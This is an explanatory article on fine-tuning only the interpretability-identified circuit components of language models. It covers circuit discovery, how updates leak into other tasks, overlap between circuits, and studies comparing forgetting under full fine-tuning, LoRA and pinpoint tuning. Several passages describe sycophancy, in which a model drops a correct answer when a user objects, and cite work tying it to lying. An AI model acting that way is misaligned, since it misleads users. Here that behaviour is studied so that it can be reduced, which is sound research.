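# Forgetting and off-task effects when only circuit components are fine-tuned

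## What does it mean to fine-tune only a circuit, and what counts as forgetting?

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already been trained on a large body of general data. Developers use it to make a language model better at one task, such as arithmetic, or sentiment analysis in a language with little written material. As the model improves at the new task, it often gets worse at others it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

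One proposed remedy comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Its methods can identify a circuit, a limited set of internal parts on which the model's performance of a task depends. In circuit-restricted fine-tuning, developers update only the weights of those parts. Several groups report that models trained this way forget less. It is less clear whether the choice of parts is the reason, because the same parts may also serve other tasks.

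### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 6.74 billion weights, the vector has 4,096 entries. It passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two additions in this form, leaving out a normalisation step:

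x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total x is the residual stream. Whatever one component adds to it becomes part of the input to every later component.

The attention step consists of separate attention heads, 32 per layer in Llama-2-7B and 1,024 in all. Each head moves information between positions in the text using four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the current position draws on each earlier one, and the value and output matrices determine what the head carries over and adds to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to get the activation of each MLP neuron, and multiplies these activations by another matrix. Depending on the study, "component" can mean a head, an MLP layer, an MLP neuron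 or a single weight matrix.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the common alternative, trains far fewer parameters. It freezes an original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together hold 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Adding BA can still change every entry of the matrix the model uses, and since W usually holds the weights of all the attention heads in its layer, LoRA can change all of those heads.

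### Finding the circuit

*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, represents the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the paths between them. A circuit is the part of the graph causally responsible for one behaviour. Researchers find it by intervening on components and observing the output.

Path patching does this one component at a time. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, paired prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with counterfactuals in which "nothing" replaces "plus". They ran the model on both prompts and recorded every component's output. Then they ran the first prompt again, replacing one component's output with its value from the second prompt and holding all the others at their values from the first. A component's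 score is the relative change in the logit (the raw output score) of the correct answer, averaged over many pairs. In Llama-2-7B, the swap cut the logit by more than 5% for only a small number of heads, mostly in layers 12 to 17, and by 14% for the head they single out. Because the other components stay fixed, the score measures only a component's direct effect on the answer, so a head that matters only through a later head will score low.

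*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same procedure to sycophancy, which here means the model's habit of apologising and dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The paired prompts were "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" and "I do think that is true, are you sure?" Patching components one at a time is slow on a large model, so many groups use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once.

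Another method finds a circuit by learning a mask over all the heads at once. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, gave each head a number m between 0 and 1 and replaced its output with (1 − m) times its value on a base prompt plus m times its value on a contrasting prompt. They used gradient descent to adjust every m to make the contrasting answer more likely, with a penalty on the sum of the m's to discourage using more heads than necessary. Training gradually pushed each m towards 0 or 1, and the heads near 1 formed the circuit. Such a circuit can be large. The one for science questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total.

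A knockout check tests the result. Researchers replace the outputs of the chosen components with zero or, more often, with an average taken over other prompts, and measure what the model loses. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, used two such scores for a circuit C:

- knockout = 100 × (full accuracy − accuracy without C) / full accuracy
- faithfulness = 100 × accuracy with only C active / full accuracy

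A high knockout score means that the model needs C for the task. High faithfulness means that the attention heads in C are nearly sufficient for the task, with the MLPs left active throughout. The circuit for Indonesian sentiment classification in Llama-3.2-1B scored 53 on knockout and 81 on faithfulness.

A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is unique. Seth and colleagues ran six circuit-discovery algorithms on GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. They compared the results with 15 attention heads from a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped by hand for this task. One algorithm's circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 (out of 1) on two tests of faithfulness, yet its 15 top-ranked components included none of those heads, and 12 of the 15 were MLP layers. "The circuit for a task" therefore means the circuit that a particular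 method found with particular prompts and cut-off.

### Confining training to it

The simplest way to confine training to a circuit is to freeze all the other weights. Chen and colleagues run the whole model to compute its error, but update only the chosen heads. The frozen parts still affect the result, since the error depends on them too. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, groups of heads share their key and value matrices, so training those matrices for one head would also change the other heads in its group. For these models, Chen and colleagues train only the query and output matrices.

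Freezing individual heads is awkward because software often stores all the heads of a layer in one matrix and freezes whole matrices. Nur'aini and colleagues instead mask gradients head by head. They compute the gradient for the full matrix, then set it to zero outside the slices that belong to selected heads. They also train the model's normalisation weights, which belong to no head, so their update extends slightly beyond the circuit. Weights with a zero gradient can still change, because optimisers with weight decay shrink weights slightly at each step regardless of the gradient, unless the program masks the decay too.

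Restricted training can differ from full fine-tuning in more than which weights are updated. In the arithmetic study, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each layer's gradients by the ratio of total heads to trained heads in that layer, so training two of 32 heads multiplies the gradients by 16.

Some methods use a circuit to guide fine-tuning but don't restrict training to it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, give LoRA a higher rank in the layers where the circuit's edges change most during training. This is still LoRA, so evidence about it does not transfer directly to circuit-restricted fine-tuning.

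### How much of the model is trained

Each attention head in Llama-2-7B has four matrices of 4,096 by 128 entries (128 is 4,096 divided by the 32 heads in each layer), for a total of 2,097,152 weights. Thirty-two heads have 67.1 million weights, which is 1.0% of the model's 6.74 billion, but they make up 3.1% of its 1,024 heads. The percentage of components therefore differs from the percentage of weights, and the gap varies from study to study.

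| Study | Model | Heads trained | Share of heads | Weights trained | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (arithmetic); Chen and colleagues (sycophancy) | Llama-2-7B | 32 of 1,024 | 3.1% | 67.1 million | 1.0% |
| Chen and colleagues (sycophancy) | Mistral-7B | 32 of 1,024 | 3.1% | 33.6 million | 0.5% |
| Nur'aini and colleagues (sentiment) | Llama-3.2-1B | 63 of 512 | 12.3% | 29.1 million | 2.4% |
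| Nur'aini and colleagues (sentiment) | Llama-3.2-3B | 52.5 of 672 | 7.8% | 77.4 million | 2.4% |

(The head counts for the Llama-3.2 models are averages over four runs, rounded for the smaller model.)

MLP layers complicate the comparison further, because one MLP layer in this model has about 135 million weights, twice as many as all 32 of the heads that Zhang and colleagues trained. When they added three MLP layers to those heads, the number of trained weights rose from 67 million to 473 million.

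LoRA is even harder to place on this scale. The LoRA baseline Nur'aini and colleagues used on Llama-3.2-1B trains 0.85 million parameters, equal to 0.07% of the model's size. But it modifies the query and value matrices of every layer, which contain about 84 million weights, nearly three times as many as circuit training updated. None of these counts measures how far the weights moved, so updating fewer weights doesn't necessarily change the model less.

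### Forgetting and spillover

The target task is the one that training is meant to improve, and the target gain is the improvement on that task. Off-task spillover is any change in behaviour outside the target task, for better or worse. Forgetting is the harmful part of spillover, in which the model loses an ability it had before. Spillover can also be beneficial, as when a model trained to resist sycophancy gets better at writing code, so an average over several benchmarks can hide forgetting if gains on some offset losses on others.

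Most studies measure retention by comparing the model's benchmark scores on other tasks before and after training, which can detect forgetting only on the tasks tested. Zhang and colleagues used MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and CSQA, a question-answering set. Chen and colleagues tested the sycophancy models on reasoning, school mathematics and programming. Nur'aini and colleagues chose tasks by how similar they were to the target. After training on a regional language such as Javanese or Acehnese, they tested sentiment in Indonesian, where they had located the circuit, along with emotion classification, a related task, and topic classification, a less related one.

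Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no test questions. It compares the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model assign to the next token, and it is zero when they agree exactly. Chen and colleagues computed it on 1,000 web texts, each cut to at most 128 tokens. Rojas Nunez and colleagues instead took the average, over prompts x from the retention tasks, of

KL = Σ p_original(token | x) × log [ p_original(token | x) / p_tuned(token | x) ]

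where the sum runs over possible next tokens. KL divergence measures spillover rather than forgetting, since an improvement raises it just as damage does. The two can come apart: Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe a model that had drifted further from the original by this measure and yet retained more of its earlier abilities.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 14 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Nur'aini and colleagues measured it on Indonesian Wikipedia, where Llama-3.2-1B scored 14.16 before any training. A jump in perplexity is a sign of broad damage to the model's language ability, but a steady perplexity is weaker evidence that nothing was forgotten, because a model can lose a narrow skill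 that ordinary text rarely requires.

### The containment argument

The case for expecting less forgetting from circuit-restricted training rests on three premises:

1. Circuit C carries the target task.
2. Training only C changes only what C does.
3. Other tasks do not depend on C.

If all three hold, training C can improve the target task without changing performance on others. The published rationales are looser, and they mix arguments about how many parameters are trained with arguments about which ones. Zhang and colleagues expect little harm to other abilities because they adjust "only a small fraction of the parameters". That reason would apply equally to a small set of heads picked at random. Chen and colleagues add that their method holds fixed the weights that have little to do with sycophancy. Only the argument about which parameters are trained gives the circuit itself a role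 in protecting other tasks.

C may carry the task before training but not afterwards. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) raises this objection for tasks that are new to the model. Interpretability methods can locate only what a model already does, so the parts they identify may not be the ones that training would use. Wang and colleagues' comparisons of circuits at successive stages of fine-tuning bear on this, as do experiments that train the same number of randomly chosen heads. If C did not carry the task, training would have to build the new ability from heads that had been doing something else, which could damage their existing functions as well as limit the gain on the target task.

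Training only the circuit C leaves all other weights frozen, but it can still change how the rest of the model behaves. A retrained head adds something different to the residual stream, so later components receive different inputs even though their weights are unchanged. Detecting these effects requires examining the whole model's activations and outputs after training, not just which weights were updated.

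The most contested point is whether other tasks depend on C. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites work showing that neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that one component serves several unrelated functions. The direct test is to knock out the circuit for one task and score the model on others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such tests for heads tied to mathematics, code, rhyming and swearing, along with a search for "universal heads" that contribute to many tasks.

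## How can a change confined to a circuit affect unrelated tasks?

Attention heads retrained to improve arithmetic are also used when the model writes a poem or translates text. How much the retraining harms another task depends on how that task and arithmetic use the retrained weights, as the algebra of a single weight matrix shows.

### How an update for one task reaches another

Take one matrix W in the circuit, which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. An example from the target task, A, gives the input x_A. Let δ_A be the gradient of the error on that example with respect to the matrix's output. It points in the direction that would raise the error fastest. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by

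ΔW = −η δ_A x_Aᵀ

where δ_A x_Aᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is entry i of δ_A times entry j of x_A. Now suppose that a prompt from an unrelated task, B, gives the same matrix the input x_B. Its output changes by

ΔW x_B = −η (x_A · x_B) δ_A

The output on A's own example changes by −η (x_A · x_A) δ_A. The two shifts lie along the same line and differ only in the factor in brackets. For inputs of length 1, x_A · x_A equals 1 and x_A · x_B is the cosine of the angle between the inputs, so at a cosine of 0.3, B's output shifts 30% as far as A's. For example, with x_A = (1, 0), x_B = (0.3, 0.95), δ_A = (2, −1) and η = 0.1, A's output moves by (−0.2, 0.1) and B's by (−0.06, 0.03).

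No other weight in the network appears in this formula, so freezing the others doesn't change the leak. The leak is zero only when the two inputs are at right angles. The inputs to a matrix all come from the same residual stream, and anything they have in common raises their cosine. In a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016. But if every input of length 1 has a component of 0.55 along one common direction, and the inputs are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.55², or about 0.3.

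Over a training run, B's output shifts by the sum of the individual examples' effects. These effects add up when the examples push the output in the same direction and partly cancel when they don't. The formula is exact only for plain gradient descent, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient separately.

The share of task A's shift that reaches task B can also be larger than the cosine suggests if a method trains something other than a weight matrix. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) freezes all the weights and learns a fixed vector to add to the output of each selected head. The model adds that vector for every prompt, so at those heads task B gets all of task A's shift.

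The change in the retrained component's output also reaches the frozen layers after it. An MLP's non-linear function may absorb the change, or amplify it by activating neurons that were inactive. A new query or key matrix has a less direct effect, in that the head may take information from a different word. Full fine-tuning could adapt the later layers to their new inputs, but it would do so to reduce the error on the training task, which doesn't measure performance on unrelated tasks.

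### When restriction reduces the damage

A shift in B's output is spillover, but it need not be forgetting. Let δ_B be the gradient of B's error with respect to the output of the same matrix. For a small step, B's error changes by

−η (x_A · x_B)(δ_A · δ_B)

When x_A · x_B is positive, the error on B falls if δ_A and δ_B point in broadly the same direction and rises if they point in opposite directions.

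Leaving out −η, this expression is the inner product of the two tasks' gradients for W: multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. In that form it extends to any number of matrices. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two errors over every weight in the circuit C. One small step lowers the error on A by η‖g_A‖², where ‖g_A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g_A, and it changes the error on B by −η g_A · g_B. Dividing the harm by the gain gives

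damage to B per unit of gain on A = −(g_A · g_B) / ‖g_A‖²

To first order, restricting training to C protects B if this ratio is smaller for C than for the whole network. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the test.

| Weights trained | Conflict with B, −(g_A · g_B) | Squared gradient for A, ‖g_A‖² | Damage to B per unit of gain on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
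| High-conflict circuit | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Low-conflict circuit | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

Each circuit has 40% of the network's squared gradient for A. The high-conflict circuit has 80% of the conflict with B, so training only that circuit doubles the damage to B per unit of gain on A, compared with training the whole network. The low-conflict circuit has 20%, so training it alone halves the damage.

Comparing the methods after the same number of steps would hide this. At equal learning rates, a step on the high-conflict circuit raises the error on B by 8η, less than the 10η from a step on the whole network, but it lowers the error on A by only 40η instead of 100η. Matching the 100η reduction takes a circuit step 2.5 times as large, which raises the error on B by 20η. Retention scores are therefore hard to interpret without the gain on the target task.

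By the same test, training fewer weights does not in itself protect unrelated tasks. A random tenth of the weights would have, on average, a tenth of the conflict and a tenth of the squared gradient, so the ratio would stay close to 0.10. A circuit does better only if its weights have less conflict relative to their squared gradient than the model's weights do overall.

The ratio at the start of training may not hold at the end, because gradients change as the weights move. If the model already performs B about as well as it can, g_B is close to zero, so the first-order damage almost disappears and leaves a term that grows with the square of the change in the weights. The size of the total update then matters as well as its location. The ratio also describes only one task B, so a circuit with little effect on translation could still conflict strongly with programming.

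### Shared functions and crowded components

Whether the two gradients agree depends partly on why the tasks share a component. Both tasks may rely on the same function, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, in which case training that improves the copying can help both. Or the component may have two unrelated functions, one for each task, and then there is no particular reason to expect a change that improves one to help the other.

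The functions of a polysemantic head don't necessarily interfere with each other. In Llama-2-7B, each head feeds a 128-dimensional vector into its output matrix, so one function could in principle use 64 of those dimensions and another the remaining 64. The inputs for the two functions would then be orthogonal, and updating the output matrix for one would not affect the other.

Superposition, which means storing more features (directions that stand for particular properties of the text) than the space has dimensions, makes such a clean division impossible. A 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 directions at right angles to each other. If a head stores 1,280 features there, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.08 or more in absolute value, however the model arranges them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives superposition as one reason why circuits for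 different tasks share components, since two tasks can use different features of the same head or MLP layer.

The best evidence that attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that one head has multiple unrelated roles, comes from sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can interpret many of the features. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one on the combined head outputs of each layer in GPT-2 Small. One feature might respond when the text is inside a question, and another when a number should follow the one before it. Each feature's direction splits into one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates that head's share in writing the feature. For each of the model's 144 heads, they examined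 the text that activated the ten features in which the head had the highest share. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

That figure depends on human judgement about which features are unrelated. It also doesn't establish how much the roles overlap geometrically, and so how much training one would disturb another. But given that figure, a circuit of heads chosen for one task is unlikely to do nothing else. Even heads well known for one behaviour have others. In a model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes, the head that attends most strongly to the previous token puts only about 60% of its attention there.

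*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the clearest case of two tasks reusing one function. The paper uses path patching to find the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the previous section, in which the model should follow "Robert gave a ring to" with the name of the other person in the story. In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from a list in the prompt and copy it, though they have little in common on the surface.

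Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both. Some of the shared heads detect a repeated word, and others, called mover heads, copy the chosen item into the output. The circuits differ in how the model directs the mover heads' attention. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, and a "negative mover" head lowers that name's score. In Colored Objects, three other heads gather information about which object the question concerns.

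A head that appears in both circuits may do a different job in each, so Merullo and colleagues tested this by intervention. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly, and the inhibition heads were giving no useful signal. The researchers forced those heads and the negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours, as they would to the wrong name in the name task. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

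This is good evidence of a common mechanism, but Merullo and colleagues changed attention while the model was running and did not train the heads. Fine-tuning the mover heads on the name task might make them copy more reliably in general, which could help Colored Objects. But it might also make them favour names over other words, which would harm Colored Objects.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a set of attention heads that models reuse for both sycophancy and lying. Training heads to resist sycophancy, as in the work described earlier, could therefore make a model more or less likely to lie. The paper ranks a model's N heads by how much each one's output differs between contrasting prompts, and compares the top √N heads for each task. Two unrelated rankings would share about one of these heads on average, which gives a chance baseline for the overlap.

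*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studies how small transformers reuse attention heads across related arithmetic tasks during training. It replaces the output of each of the 36 heads with an average and records how much accuracy drops. This produces one map of important heads for addition and another for subtraction, and the average difference between the maps measures how much the tasks rely on different heads. The paper then relates this measure to how well the model handles inputs longer than those it trained on. If shared heads carry skill from one task to the other, keeping the tasks on separate heads would prevent that transfer as well as avoid the risk of interference.

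Small networks that do not process language allow a more direct study of forgetting. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) examines networks that compute y = |x|, a V-shaped curve. A network can generate both arms of the V from one slope, or fit each region with its own tangle of weights. Lehman and Stanley trained networks towards a variation of the curve and back many times, using only positive x, and then measured the error on negative x.

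The networks in which one mechanism produced both arms forgot substantially less than conventionally trained networks that began with an equally good fit. When the arms share a mechanism, training on one also changes the other, and training back restores both. Zero leakage is therefore not always ideal. But the advantage held only for changes that fitted the shared structure. Too large a jump in the slope, or training on asymmetric data, could break the symmetry. It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, because Lehman and Stanley built some of these networks by hand and took others from a system in which people bred images interactively.

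In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared shared and separate heads under actual fine-tuning. They trained a model that controls a robot arm on two tasks, putting a marker in a mug and putting a cube in a bowl. In one version they trained a separate set of 20 heads for each task, and in the other they trained a single set of 20 for both.

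| Task | Success with separate heads | Success with shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Marker in mug (trained) | 45% | 40% |
| Cube in bowl (trained) | 65% | 47.5% |
| Pick up mug (not trained) | 12.5% | 20% |

One would expect this pattern if sharing heads causes interference between the trained tasks but helps with a new one. However, each figure comes from only 40 trials, with eight successes against five on the new task, so chance could account for any of the three gaps. The version with separate sets also trained up to twice as many heads, which may explain its better scores on the trained tasks. Both versions trained MLP layers as well, so the tasks were not fully separate even when their heads were.

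### How much of the model do tasks share?

Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that seemed to need a similar procedure, so the 78% overlap is probably near the top of the range. They also mapped a circuit for a less similar task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only four of its 18 components also belonged to the Colored Objects circuit, and three to the name circuit. In the circuit for recalling capital cities, four of the 16 components, all mover heads, belonged to both of the original circuits.

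Later studies compare more tasks in larger models. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concern its use, such as recalling a fact or keeping track of objects in a story. For three tasks, Yin and colleagues trained a scaling factor on each head and selected the heads whose outputs changed most.

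Most of these studies report overlap as a Jaccard index (intersection over union), which is the number of items in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no items.

| Study | What it counts | Tasks compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Attention heads | Two similar tasks | 0.78 |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP layers | Six varied tasks | 0.56 |
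| Li and Subramani | MLP neurons | The same six tasks | Near 0 for almost every pair |
| Hanna and colleagues | Edges between components | Ten varied tasks | 0.11 (median) |
| Yin and colleagues | Heads selected for training | Three reasoning and truthfulness tasks | Less than a third of each set |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. If a head receives its important input from different earlier components in tasks A and B, the two circuits share the head but not the edge leading to it. Fine-tuning changes the head's weights regardless of which edge matters, so a low edge overlap is weak evidence that training on A would leave B unaffected. An overlap of 0.11 is also well above chance. Hanna and colleagues' circuits contained on average between 0.7% and 3% of a model's edges, depending on the task, and two random sets of 2% would have an overlap of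 only about 0.01.

The figure of 0.56, however, probably overstates the sharing that matters when researchers train only heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Of the three shared heads, one attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whichever words were relevant to the task. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, heavy overlap was almost unavoidable. Each prompt's circuit consisted of the top 10% of components, or about 23 of 234, and MLP layers made up more than 93% of the circuits. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so any two such circuits must share most of their MLP layers.

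Li and Subramani also knocked out each task's circuit by setting its outputs to zero, then measured accuracy on all six tasks. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is knocked out, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is knocked out. They tested circuits found with EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching, and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

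| Circuit made of | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt the task little more than removing another task's circuit. Replacing the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusion. This is evidence against the premise that other tasks do not depend on the circuit, at least where the circuit includes MLP layers. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components in the addition circuit that were not in the circuit it was paired with cut the model's accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25%.

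Knocking out a component shows whether a task depends on it, but not whether fine-tuning the component would harm that task. Deleting a component's output is a far larger change than a step of fine-tuning, and it hurts every task that needs the component. Training can instead move the output in a direction that suits several tasks. The sign of g_A · g_B, the dot product of the two tasks' gradients over the shared components, would distinguish training that harms the other task from training that suits both. Computing it takes one backward pass on data from each task.

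The larger gaps for neurons suggest that choosing weights more finely might avoid more of the off-task effects. But the neurons a model uses for a task vary from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. Training only the recurring neurons would therefore leave out most of those that matter on a typical prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

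Which components a circuit includes also depends on the method used to find it. For the same task, the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP layers. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more than that. Some of the measured sharing between tasks may therefore arise because a method tends to rank the same influential components highly, whatever the task. A developer who picks a circuit because it seems to avoid other tasks could also get a different result with another method.

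Tasks can also overlap because they share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this possibility in its own comparison of two yes-or-no tasks. Heads that help with both might be combining evidence in the same way, or they might only be producing the word "yes". This matters for fine-tuning because a change in how the model produces "yes" could affect any task with that answer format, even one with unrelated content.

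Another way to compare circuits is to test whether one task's circuit can perform another task. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) ran five models on prompts from one task while keeping the normal activations only along the edges of another task's circuit. Everywhere else, they substituted activations from a prompt with a different answer. Arithmetic circuits did poorly on grammar and word meaning, and circuits for grammar and word meaning did poorly on arithmetic. But arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words had similar circuits, so the separation depends more on the operation than on the vocabulary.

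This is some of the best evidence that certain abilities are separate within a model, and it suggests that arithmetic training might not affect grammar. But Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove that circuits are independent. In some cases, one circuit did another's task better than their few shared edges would suggest, perhaps because a small number of edges matter a great deal to several tasks. If so, two circuits could share only a few components and still interfere with each other through them.

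Two circuits can also share many edges when neither can do the other's task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. The median edge overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit could handle the other's variant, and 0.54 when each could handle both. Overlap alone is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. The result also makes it harder to choose which components to train, because a circuit found with one style of prompt may miss components that the model uses for another style of the same task.

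Yin and colleagues come closest to testing whether the differences between circuits matter for training. They selected heads for one task, then trained the added vectors at those heads on another. In all three models they tried, accuracy was significantly lower than with the target task's own heads on questions about common misconceptions (by up to 10 percentage points) and on reasoning from altered facts. On a family-relationship task, the choice of heads made little difference. The choice therefore matters for some target tasks, but Yin and colleagues measured the gain on the target task in this experiment, and heads that suit one task could still be needed for another.

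It is also unclear how these figures change with model size. Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on larger versions of GPT-2, looking only at each head's direct effect on the output. The name task and Colored Objects shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large, but none in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that a larger model has more routes to the same answer, so two tasks are less likely to use identical heads. Yet five of the name task's top ten heads in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on Colored Objects. A cut-off such as the top ten can therefore make two circuits look separate even when training one would change heads that are active in the other task.

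## How does forgetting compare with full fine-tuning and LoRA?

Two 2024 studies compared full fine-tuning with training only selected heads, one to reduce sycophancy and the other to improve arithmetic. In both, full fine-tuning substantially damaged other abilities, while training the selected heads did very little damage. But LoRA, which selects no circuit, preserved other abilities about as well in the one model where the sycophancy researchers tried it. A December 2025 study found similar results and included a run in which the same training could change the whole model.

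### Full fine-tuning in the two 2024 studies

Chen and colleagues call their method pinpoint tuning. They built their training dialogues from 20,000 questions from each of four sets, two of them mathematical. In every dialogue the assistant answers a question, the user doubts the answer, and the assistant explains the correct one. The assistant stands by its first answer if it was right and apologises if it was wrong. They trained each model twice from the same starting point, once with full fine-tuning and once on only the heads that path patching had ranked highest. They tuned 32 heads in the 7B models, 64 in Llama-2-13B and 192 in Llama-2-70B.

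Truthfulness, one of the two target scores, is the percentage of correct first answers that the model keeps after the user challenges them. The off-task tests were StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts), GSM8K (school math problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). KL is the fine-tuned model's divergence from the original model on web text.

| Model | Training | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | KL |
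|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 21.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 16.5 | – |
| | Full | 80.0 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 0.0494 |
| | Pinpoint | 80.3 | 43.8 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 0.0043 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 | 23.2 | – |
| | Full | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 | 18.3 | 0.0476 |
| | Pinpoint | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 | 20.7 | 0.0026 |
| Llama-2-70B | None | 23.7 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 37.8 | – |
| | Full | 86.1 | 56.0 | 45.3 | 8.9 | 0.0560 |
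| | Pinpoint | 91.3 | 63.8 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 0.0035 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.6 | 65.8 | 42.6 | 29.3 | – |
| | Full | 78.5 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 20.1 | 0.1046 |
| | Pinpoint | 84.7 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 36.0 | 0.0008 |

Full fine-tuning lowered all twelve off-task scores, by between 1 and 58 points. Pinpoint tuning lowered three of them, by at most 2.4 points, and its KL divergence was at least 11 times smaller. Pinpoint tuning also matched or beat full fine-tuning on truthfulness in every model, so its better retention did not come from learning less.

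Mistral-7B probably fell to 8% on StrategyQA because it mostly stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored, not because it lost the ability to answer. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score around 50%. The small GSM8K gains in three of the models may come from the worked mathematics in the training dialogues, which makes GSM8K similar to the target task.

Full fine-tuning also made the model less accurate on the questions in the sycophancy test. Before any challenge from the user, the original Llama-2-13B answered 49.0% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% after full fine-tuning and 47.0% after pinpoint tuning. The truthfulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only the questions that a model got right at first. Some of the training dialogues begin with a wrong answer from the assistant, which may have taught the fully tuned model to answer incorrectly. On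 MMLU, whose training split supplied a quarter of the dialogues, neither method changed the score by more than 0.2 points.

In a smaller experiment with the same model, Chen and colleagues trained 64 heads that they had selected for mathematics. The model's GSM8K score rose from 33.9% to 43.5%, and it also became less sycophantic. When a user challenged a correct answer, the original model did not admit a mistake in 0.1% of cases, compared with 20.1% for the retrained model. The researchers then averaged the weight changes from the mathematics and sycophancy runs and added the result to the original model. The combined model kept two thirds of the gain in mathematics and all of the reduction in sycophancy, so at least these two updates did not interfere much with each other.

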